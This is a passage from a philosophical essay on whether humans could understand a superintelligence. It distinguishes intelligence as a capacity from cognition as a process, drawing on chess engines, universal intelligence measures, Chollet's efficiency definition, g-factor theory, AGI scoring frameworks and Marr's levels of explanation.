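# Intelligence, cognition and whether humans could understand a superintelligence

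## The question and the words it uses

A superintelligence usually means a system that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Whether humans could understand one is a long-running question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and people who disagree about it often mean different things. Some are asking about the machine's proofs and inventions, while others are asking about the processes behind them. Saying that humans could not understand it may mean that nobody could follow every step, or that nobody could even tell whether an answer was right. Chess is useful for separating these meanings because its players are built very differently but can be compared by a single measure of who is better.

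### Three chess players

Chess players include grandmasters, conventional chess programs and neural networks that taught themselves the game. A grandmaster such as Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, looks at a handful of candidate moves, recognises patterns from thousands of earlier games, forms a plan and calculates a few lines deeply.

The conventional program is Stockfish, in the version that won the 2016 computer chess championship. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Human experts listed features that matter in chess, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. The program scores a position $s$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, $v = \phi(s)^\top w$. This score is crude, so Stockfish applies it to positions many moves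 ahead. It searched about 70 million positions a second and stopped searching any line it could prove inferior to another. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the human world champion in 1997, had a very similar design.

AlphaZero, the self-taught network, came from the company DeepMind. It began with the rules and random play, and nobody told it that king safety matters. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers come from training. AlphaZero's takes a position and returns a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. These steer a search through possible continuations, which yields an improved set of move preferences, $\pi$. The program plays both sides of a game this way, observes the result $z$, and adjusts the network's numbers $\theta$ to reduce

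$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

This pulls the estimate towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards those the search produced, while the last term keeps the numbers small. The finished program searched only 80,000 positions a second, roughly one for every 900 that Stockfish searched. Silver and colleagues call this selectiveness arguably more human-like.

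AlphaZero, Stockfish and Kramnik can all be placed on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate people and programmers use to rate engines. It predicts that a player with a lead of $D$ points will take a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of the points in a match, where a draw counts as half. In 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over that version under those match conditions. Kramnik would rate well below both, since programs had been extending their lead over human champions for two decades.

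An Elo rating depends only on results, so two machines that work quite differently but get the same results would get the same rating. How strong a player is and how it picks its moves are therefore separate facts about it. In this analogy, strength corresponds to intelligence, and the way a player picks its moves corresponds to cognition. The analogy is limited because intelligence is supposed to be general, while chess strength applies to one game. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it had to train a separate network for each game.

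### Intelligence and cognition

Neither ordinary speech nor science keeps "intelligence" and "cognition" apart. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found no standard one. Most name an ability, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Others name processes, such as one psychologist's list of sensation, perception, association, memory and so on. Hans Eysenck used "intelligence" for three things, which he labelled A (the biology of the brain), B (its effects in everyday behaviour) and C (test scores). Gogola (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, still finds no agreed definition in neuroscience.

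"Cognition" is just as loose a term. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), a forum of eleven researchers, opens with an etymology in which the fifteenth-century word already covers both an ability to comprehend and an act or process of knowing. *Mind the mind*, an article on the use of the term in environmental research, lists modern definitions that range from the processing of sensory information to the capacity to plan. *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* reports that when about 70 psychology undergraduates were asked to define cognition, some described an ability and others described mental processes. One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection describes intelligence as "cognitive ability", which leaves little distinction between the two words.

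Tim Bayne, a philosopher in the 2019 forum, thinks that any definition of cognition has to involve some stipulation. From here on, *intelligence* means a general capacity to learn, reason and reach goals in many situations, judged by what a system achieves. This is close to Legg and Hutter's summary of their collection, an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they also turned into a formal measure. *Cognition* means the set of internal processes by which a system represents information, reasons and decides. This is closest to the definition that the psychologist Richard Byrne gave in the forum, which covers all the processes that acquire, store, retrieve and work on information, conscious or not.

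This convention is broad enough to grant Stockfish cognition, and some researchers would object. Lars Chittka, who studies animal behaviour, complained in the same forum that calling every clever piece of information processing "cognition" suggests thinking where nobody has shown any. His objection is fair about animals and plants. For the present question, though, a broad definition does less harm than a narrow one, because using a narrow one would mean assuming from the start that a machine with unfamiliar workings does not think at all.

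Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make nearly the same distinction in terms of resemblance to humans. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same mechanisms. For example, a program could play chess that looks like Kramnik's without thinking anything like him.

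### Superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition concerns only what such a machine can achieve. He was more careful about how it would work. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that a theory of how brain cells form assemblies would partly explain its behaviour. He declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design the later ones.

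The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its current meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his definition of a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

"Cognitive performance" means performance at mental tasks, whatever process produces it, though the adjective "cognitive" can be misread as describing that process. In an earlier version of the definition, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and noted that this leaves open whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did use "cognitive" to describe process, warning that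 the cognitive *architecture* of an artificial intellect might be quite unlike ours and might lead it into mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". He offered this as a possibility, not as part of the definition. A machine could satisfy the definition by thinking much as people do, only far faster, or by thinking in some way that has no human parallel.

None of the three chess systems comes close to being a superintelligence. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue in 2003 because it was smart in only one narrow domain, and the same is true of Stockfish and AlphaZero.

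Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more basic objection, that any single ranking of intelligences is arbitrary because goals and environments are so many and varied. They expect future systems to combine superhuman strengths with odd weaknesses rather than outperform people at everything. Most of this criticism does not apply to Bostrom's definition, which compares performance domain by domain and needs no total score. But "virtually all" has no clear meaning without a way to count domains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that a neutral way exists.

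### What there is to understand

Someone who asks whether we could understand a superintelligence may be asking about its output, its cognition, or what it is like to be such a system, if it is like anything. Its *output* is anything it produces that others can inspect, such as a move, a proof, a plan or an explanation.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied both AlphaZero's cognition and its output in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. To study its cognition, they probed the network for a broad range of human chess concepts and recorded where in the network and at what stage of training each one appeared. Kramnik, a co-author, studied its output by analysing its opening play. A chess lover could learn a great deal from his analysis without knowing what a neural network is.

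Neither kind of study reveals anything about subjective experience. Stockfish is open-source, so a programmer can read exactly how it evaluates a position, but will learn nothing from this about whether it has any experience. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether it is conscious, and in 2003 he added that its inner life, if it has one, may be quite different from ours. Someone could expect to follow a superintelligence's proofs without expecting ever to know what it is like to be one.

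### Four grades of understanding

Understanding also comes in grades. Philosophers have finer accounts of it, but four grades are enough to keep most of the arguments apart:

- *Prediction* is saying in advance what a system will do or what will result from it.
- *Checking* is establishing that an output is correct, with or without seeing why.
- *Explanation* is an account of why an output is correct, or of how a system arrived at it.
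- *Grasp* is understanding an explanation well enough to apply it to new cases.

These look like the rungs of a ladder, each requiring the one below. They are not, and the chess players show why.

People can often predict the outcome of a game against a much stronger player without being able to predict the moves. A club player facing AlphaZero can be almost certain that he will lose, but he can predict few of its moves. If he could predict them all unaided, he could play them himself and would be just as strong. Stockfish's programmers can explain exactly how it chooses a move, but they still can't predict its choice in a complicated position, because nobody can do 70 million evaluations in their head. Someone with a copy of the program can run it to find the likely move without understanding how it works.

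If a chess program announces a forced mate in four, anyone who knows the rules can check the claim by trying every defence. They may end up fully convinced and still have no idea how anyone could have found it. Most moves can't be checked this way. When AlphaZero gives up a pawn for an advantage that shows thirty moves later, no person can work through all the replies, and the main evidence for the move is that the program keeps winning. People who accept the move are trusting the program's record, which may be reasonable, without having checked the move itself.

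Explanation is the most ambiguous of the four terms because it can mean a reason why an output is good or an account of how the system produced it. Kramnik might give an excellent reason why an AlphaZero move is strong, such as that it leaves the opposing bishop without useful squares, even though the network reached the move by some other route. His explanation would be right about the chess but wrong about the network's cognition. An explanation that matches the process the system actually used is called *faithful*. Explanations also differ in which fact they explain. The one-line training formula above explains how AlphaZero came to play well, but not why it made a particular knight move.

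Grasping an idea has to be tested separately from reciting it, since a student can recite that rooks belong behind passed pawns and then put the rook on the wrong square in the next game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes such a test. The researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, gave four of the world's top grandmasters a fixed amount of time to study positions that exemplified each concept, and examined whether they could comprehend and apply it.

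### Who understands, with what help, and how completely

Three more ambiguities run through the debate, and writers often slide from one reading to another without notice.

"Humans" can mean one person or humanity as a whole. Bostrom observed in 1998 that the scientific community performs tasks that no individual could, even though it is not an intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Checking seems easier to divide among people than grasp. If twenty specialists each verify one part of a long proof, and somebody confirms that the parts fit, the community has checked the proof even if no member has read all of it. Grasp is harder to divide because applying an idea to a new case usually takes somebody who has the whole idea in mind. Descriptions of the machine also differ in which sense of "humans" they use. Good compared his machine with any single man, whereas Bostrom's 2014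 book also describes a "strong superintelligence" that far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. People working together might still be able to understand a system that surpasses each of them individually.

The answer also depends on whether people may use tools. Nobody could find a chess concept in AlphaZero by looking at the network's raw numbers, but McGrath and colleagues found many using statistical probes. With a chess engine, Kramnik can check moves that he could not check alone. It would be odd to rule out such help, since people already rely on paper, telescopes and computers for most of what they know. But some tools give a verdict without reasons, which lets a person check an answer without helping them grasp it.

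Finally, "understand" can mean to understand completely or to understand well enough for some purpose. Nobody, including Kramnik himself, understands Kramnik completely, but his opponents understood him well enough to prepare for a match. A trainer looking for a lesson to teach her pupils and an engineer looking for a fault need to know different amounts about the same program, and neither needs to know everything.

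These choices produce claims of very different strength. One is that no single person, unaided, could completely understand a superintelligence, which is close to trivial and already true of AlphaZero. A much stronger claim is that all of humanity, with every instrument it can build, could never understand any of a superintelligence's outputs well enough for any purpose. This is almost certainly false, if only because one of those outputs might be a forced checkmate in four moves, which people can understand. The claims worth arguing about lie between these two, and evidence for the trivial one gives almost no support to the others.

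## Intelligence as a capacity

An Elo rating ranks chess players by their results alone. People who judge intelligence by what a system achieves might hope for a similar rating across all kinds of tasks. Researchers have proposed several, but they had trouble combining results from different tasks, which affects what "superintelligent" can mean.

### Adding up results from every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *Universal Intelligence* turns this definition into a formula. The system under test, called the agent, receives signals from an environment and responds with actions. Some of the signals are rewards, numbers that record how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and each correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins the best policy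 is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good agent works this out after some rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter believe that practically any game, puzzle or test fits this format. They restrict the measure to environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent $\pi$ then has an expected total reward, written $V_\mu^\pi$, between 0 and 1 in each environment $\mu$.

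Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so the measure cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. They define an environment's complexity, $K(\mu)$, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the weight. The *universal intelligence* of the agent is the weighted sum

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

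Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$ and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure under which agents that prefer simple hypotheses do well on average.

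Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of one, two and three bits, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's weighted score | B's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | | 0.600 | 0.600 |

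The agents have the same total score, although they are good at different things. A is nearly perfect in the simplest environment and poor in the most complex, while B does better than A in the two harder ones. Someone choosing an agent for a task like the third environment would want the individual scores, since the total would be of little use.

As with an Elo rating, you can't tell even from the full table how either agent thinks. Legg and Hutter intended this and placed no restriction on an agent's inner workings. They disagreed with R. R. Gudwin, who wanted any test of intelligence to examine a system's architecture. On their measure, a machine that found its answers in an enormous lookup table would get the same credit as one that reasoned them out.

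The measure rewards breadth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. The basic program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can exploit some regularity in nearly every environment. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes account of every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score almost as high. Very high universal intelligence is therefore not the same as superintelligence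 in Bostrom's sense, which concerns the domains that interest us.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test from it and described the task as "not straightforward". A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. A translation program between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language can multiply or divide a weight only by a limited factor, but that may be enough to change a ranking. If another language could describe the third environment in one bit and needed three for the first, A would fall to about 0.34 while B stayed at 0.6. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for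 highly intelligent machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection by rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor, although it supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments. Without that appeal, there is no obvious reason to prefer these weights to others, and whether A and B tie depends on which weights are chosen.

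### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that adding up performance is the wrong way to measure intelligence. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, but the system may be helpless if the task changes. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new situations differ from those it trained on.

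Slightly simplified, his formula for a set of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the measurer places on the task. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. $P$ (priors) is the share of a good solution that the system contained before training, and $E$ (experience) is the relevant new information it gained from training. If two systems reach the same skill under equally difficult conditions, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience, that one gets half the score.

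$GD$ is generalisation difficulty, which measures how much has to be added to a solution that merely fits the training examples. In Chollet's illustration, a program is given two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring the simplest hypothesis about their environment. Chollet adds that the shortest program for handling past situations may leave out information needed for future ones.

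Under Chollet's definition, the intelligent system in AlphaZero's case is the learning algorithm that produced the chess network. The finished network is a "skill program", the product of that system's intelligence. The Elo rating measures the network's skill. To assess the learning algorithm, one would also need to know how many games it played and how much its designers had built in. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill its output. In the terms used here, his formula still measures a capacity rather than cognition, because it counts only the information that enters the learner and the skill that comes out. Two learners could be equally efficient by different means. This capacity matters when a system meets a task for which nobody prepared it.

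Chollet's disagreement with Legg and Hutter is narrower than it looks, because their measure also favours fast learners, which lose less reward while learning. Unlike his, however, it makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter also refused to include computing resources in their definition. They wrote that a rat that could solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The dialogue's author doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Chollet does not present his definition as the only true one, but as a guide for research.

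Chollet's definition of intelligence has led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The latest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), presents unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the moves a system needs to solve each one the first time it encounters it. A system beats the test if it needs no more moves than people do, on average. The number of moves is only a rough substitute for Chollet's prior knowledge ($P$) and experience ($E$), because it doesn't measure how much relevant knowledge a system already had. Accuracy alone would leave out even more, including differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, compares cost with performance and finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

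Chollet also rejects the idea of one scale for all possible minds. His measure averages over a chosen set of tasks, and he recommends choosing tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is general only within limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He accepts that machines might one day learn more efficiently than people, or over a wider range of tasks. Their intelligence would then exceed human intelligence, but only relative to some range of tasks.

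### What the g factor measures

Psychologists have something that looks like a single scale for human intelligence. People who score above average on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to score above average on others, such as rotating shapes in the mind. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. He explained it with a general factor, *g*. This factor comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would account for the correlations among many tests. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on a varied set of tests.

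Whenever all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, a general factor follows mathematically, whatever caused the correlations. Kovacs and Conway therefore argue that the statistics do not support the view that everyone has a certain amount of general intelligence and uses it on every test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this view as the most common interpretation.

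For example, suppose one test depends on mental processes *a* and *b*, a second on *b* and *c*, and a third on *c* and *a*. The processes are independent and equally important, and each score is the sum of two of them. Any two tests share one process, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A single factor then accounts for half of the variation in all three tests, about as much as *g* does in real data, even though no process is common to all three. Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument against Spearman in 1916, and later statisticians have shown that no statistical test can distinguish overlapping processes from a single common cause.

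Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory develops Thomson's idea. They propose that test questions draw on specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and on several executive processes that direct attention and keep a goal in mind. Different questions use different combinations, but the executive processes come up more often. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, state that no single process is necessary for every question. In their model, a person's chance of answering correctly is

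$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{l} \frac{e^{s_l}}{1 + e^{s_l}}, \qquad s_l = \sum_m a_l(\theta_{lm} - b_l),$$

where $\theta_{lm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_l$ is the difficulty of the question in that domain, and $a_l$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak performers. Within a domain the terms add, so one strength can make up for a weakness. Across domains the chances multiply. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.5 chance of managing the executive part will solve it 45 per cent of the time, and no amount of spatial talent could raise that above 50. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on many tests at once, and the scores end up correlated.

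Evidence from outside statistics gives process overlap theory some support. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse, which would be odd if a person used one general ability for both. Average scores on one test of abstract reasoning have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained two or three points in half a century. Defenders of *g* can answer that the specific abilities beneath it account for these differences, and Kovacs and Conway concede that this explains some of the evidence. One supporter of *g* replied to them in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). The theory was also incomplete, because it did not specify which executive processes are involved. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three sets of data, they found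 a mismatch between their simulations and a leading model of executive function. They attributed the mismatch largely to methodological problems in earlier studies.

Whichever side is right, *g* describes differences among people. Kovacs and Conway point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody to compare them with. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, also denied that it was a mental process, since a factor, unlike a process, can be found only by observing many people. A high IQ score tells us about a person's other abilities because many of them correlate with IQ among people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already beat the human average on such tests and argue that nobody can assume the same correlations hold outside our species.

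### Two attempts to measure machines against people

Recent frameworks have tried to test many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, with up to ten points for each. A total of 100 counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

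| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have replaced both, but the problem with the total remains. Weighting the abilities equally rewards breadth, but it is as much a choice as Legg and Hutter's weighting. A system that could not store new memories, and so could not remember yesterday's conversation, might still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the individual scores as the more useful result and call GPT-5's profile "jagged". They also describe its failures as deficits in "cognitive machinery", which is a stronger claim than their tests support.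 The Cattell-Horn-Carroll classification came from factor analysis of human test scores. Conway and colleagues point out that it is a model of how those scores vary together, not a theory of how anyone's mind works.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes measuring ten "cognitive faculties" separately, without an overall score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. An evaluator would test a system on each faculty with tasks it had not seen before, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage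 of people the system outperformed on each faculty. Shane Legg, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped devise a single-number measure of intelligence in 2007.

The word "cognitive" in both frameworks could easily mislead. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so, a distinction they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. "Memory", for example, means being able to store and retrieve information by any mechanism. A system could therefore get the same profile as a human without thinking like one, and Burnell and colleagues think artificial systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. The results also depend on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

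A perfect result in either framework would fall short of superintelligence. The first framework's scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult. In the second, a system could outperform 99 per cent of the sample on every faculty and still be worse than the best mathematicians or diplomats, who would probably not be in the sample.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under Chollet's definition or that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Aguilera Briones concludes that these definitions measure different quantities. If so, better testing will not make their results agree.

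### Can minds be ranked on one line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for a single scale of intelligence is a mistake. Someone could divide all mental work into types of task, give each a weight and compute an overall score. A system might then have an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X". Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. Human vision requires extremely complex processing, but nobody can say how much it should count compared with solving verbal puzzles. Using human abilities as the standard only hides the choice of weights, because it favours tasks humans happen to be good at.

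Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their main example from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems", machines that far exceed people in some respects and fall well below them in others, such as chatbots that wrote fluently on almost any subject but struggled to count. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard, because it could become superhuman in many fields without ever having a humanlike mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this warning but have reservations about the word "savant", which many autistic people dislike as a stereotype, and prefer the term *strange intelligence*.

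A single absurd mistake is weak evidence about a system's overall ability, and so is a single brilliant success. Strange intelligences can make mistakes that people would not. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and an image classifier will confidently mislabel it. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. They compare these errors to human optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

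*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the idea of superintelligence is coherent even though intelligence is not a single quantity. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, it argues, yet there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and people.

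The three toy environments show when this reply works. Suppose a new system, C, scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. It beats both A and B in every environment, so it ranks above them under any positive weights, including those of Model X and Model Y. Another system, D, scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. With the original weights, D totals about 0.73 and beats B's 0.6, but if the first and third weights are swapped, D drops to about 0.41 and loses. The choice of weights therefore affects the rank of D, which resembles a savant system, but not that of C, which resembles a superintelligence.

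People are not quite in C's position with respect to chimpanzees, who are much better climbers. But such exceptions matter little for most purposes, and Bostrom's definition allows for them with the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is too vague to settle borderline cases, but it doesn't make clear cases doubtful.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale does not establish their prediction that machines, being built differently from people, will keep some weaknesses that people lack. A different design gives good reason to expect a profile of a different shape from ours, but a profile can differ in shape and still be higher everywhere, as C's is compared with A's and B's. Whether machines will keep falling below people in important domains is an empirical question.

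### What follows from calling a system superintelligent

Calling a system superintelligent is a claim about its results. It implies, for example, that people competing with the system in nearly any domain they care about should expect to lose. It does not specify the exact size of the system's lead, which would require deciding how much each domain counts, or identify the few domains in which people might still do better.

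The claim also leaves open how the system thinks and where its abilities came from. They might come from vast built-in knowledge, more training than a person could get in a lifetime, or the ability to learn very quickly from little data. Systems of all three kinds could perform equally well in every domain tested so far, but the one that learns quickly would be the most likely to do well in a new one.

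The definition favours human understanding in one respect. Explaining things to people is a domain of interest, so a superintelligence would be a better teacher than any human unless teaching were one of its few exceptions. But a system that can teach people a proof may still be unable to describe its own thinking, which requires accurate knowledge of its own processes. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, so a system capable of giving a faithful explanation might still not give one. Even if a superintelligence taught well and willingly, people would have to be capable of learning what it taught.

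## Cognition as a process

People often misdescribe their own thinking, and a machine might do the same. To tell whether it has, we need a way to describe what its thinking consists of. A widely used approach comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose ideas Burnell and colleagues drew on.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks.

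- The *computational* level describes the problem: what the system computes, and why that suits its purpose.
- The *algorithmic* level describes the procedure: how the system represents what goes in and what comes out, and the steps that turn one into the other.
- The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

A schoolchild and a computer adding 36 and 59 are solving the same problem. The child writes the numbers in columns, adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The computer works in binary, where each column is worth twice the one to its right, so 36 is 100100, 59 is 111011, and the sum is 1011111, or 95. The computer also carries once, but at the left-hand end, and it never represents the number 15. The two procedures differ even though they always give the same answer. The child could swap her pencil for chalk,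 and an engineer could build the binary adder from relays instead of transistors, without changing a step of either procedure.

Cognition belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, but the other levels still matter. Nobody could recognise the child's marks as addition without knowing what problem she was solving, and her speed and how often she forgets a carry depend on her brain. Intelligence is closer to the computational level because it concerns which problems a system can solve, though Marr's scheme only describes problems and does not measure how well anyone solves them.

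In a neural network, the implementation level is the many multiplications and additions running on computer chips. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know this level almost completely. They can read every number in the network, repeat any run exactly and change any part. They still don't know the procedure, because training produced it and nobody designed it.

An explanation of a network can therefore be right in two ways. It has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network. Column addition predicts every answer that a binary adder will give, so it is a behaviourally faithful account of the adder, but it gets the steps wrong. Here, "faithfulness" on its own means explanatory faithfulness.

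### Which processes count as cognition

Marr's scheme applies to anything that processes information, and some philosophers think cognition must be something narrower. They want a *mark of the cognitive*, a set of conditions that every case of cognition meets and nothing else does. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa called for one in 2001, during a dispute over whether things outside the head, such as a notebook, could be part of a person's thinking. Facchin explains in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that the mark is supposed to settle such questions, including whether plants and bacteria have cognition. He argues that nobody can identify one while cognitive science remains in its present state. Akagi (2017) also describes a felt need for a definition that nobody has supplied, in *Rethinking the problem of cognition*.

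Some philosophers have proposed that a state is cognitive only if it has a meaning of its own. The digits on a calculator stand for ninety-five only because people read them that way, so the calculator doesn't meet this condition. It is much harder to say whether a language model does, because it learned its words from people but can also use them in sentences that nobody has written before.

One contribution to the forum by Bayne and colleagues sets another strict condition, that cognition requires concepts. On this view, a creature that can represent a lion as wanting to eat her, but can't represent herself as wanting to eat the lion, doesn't really have the concepts involved. She must also be able to think about lions when none are around.

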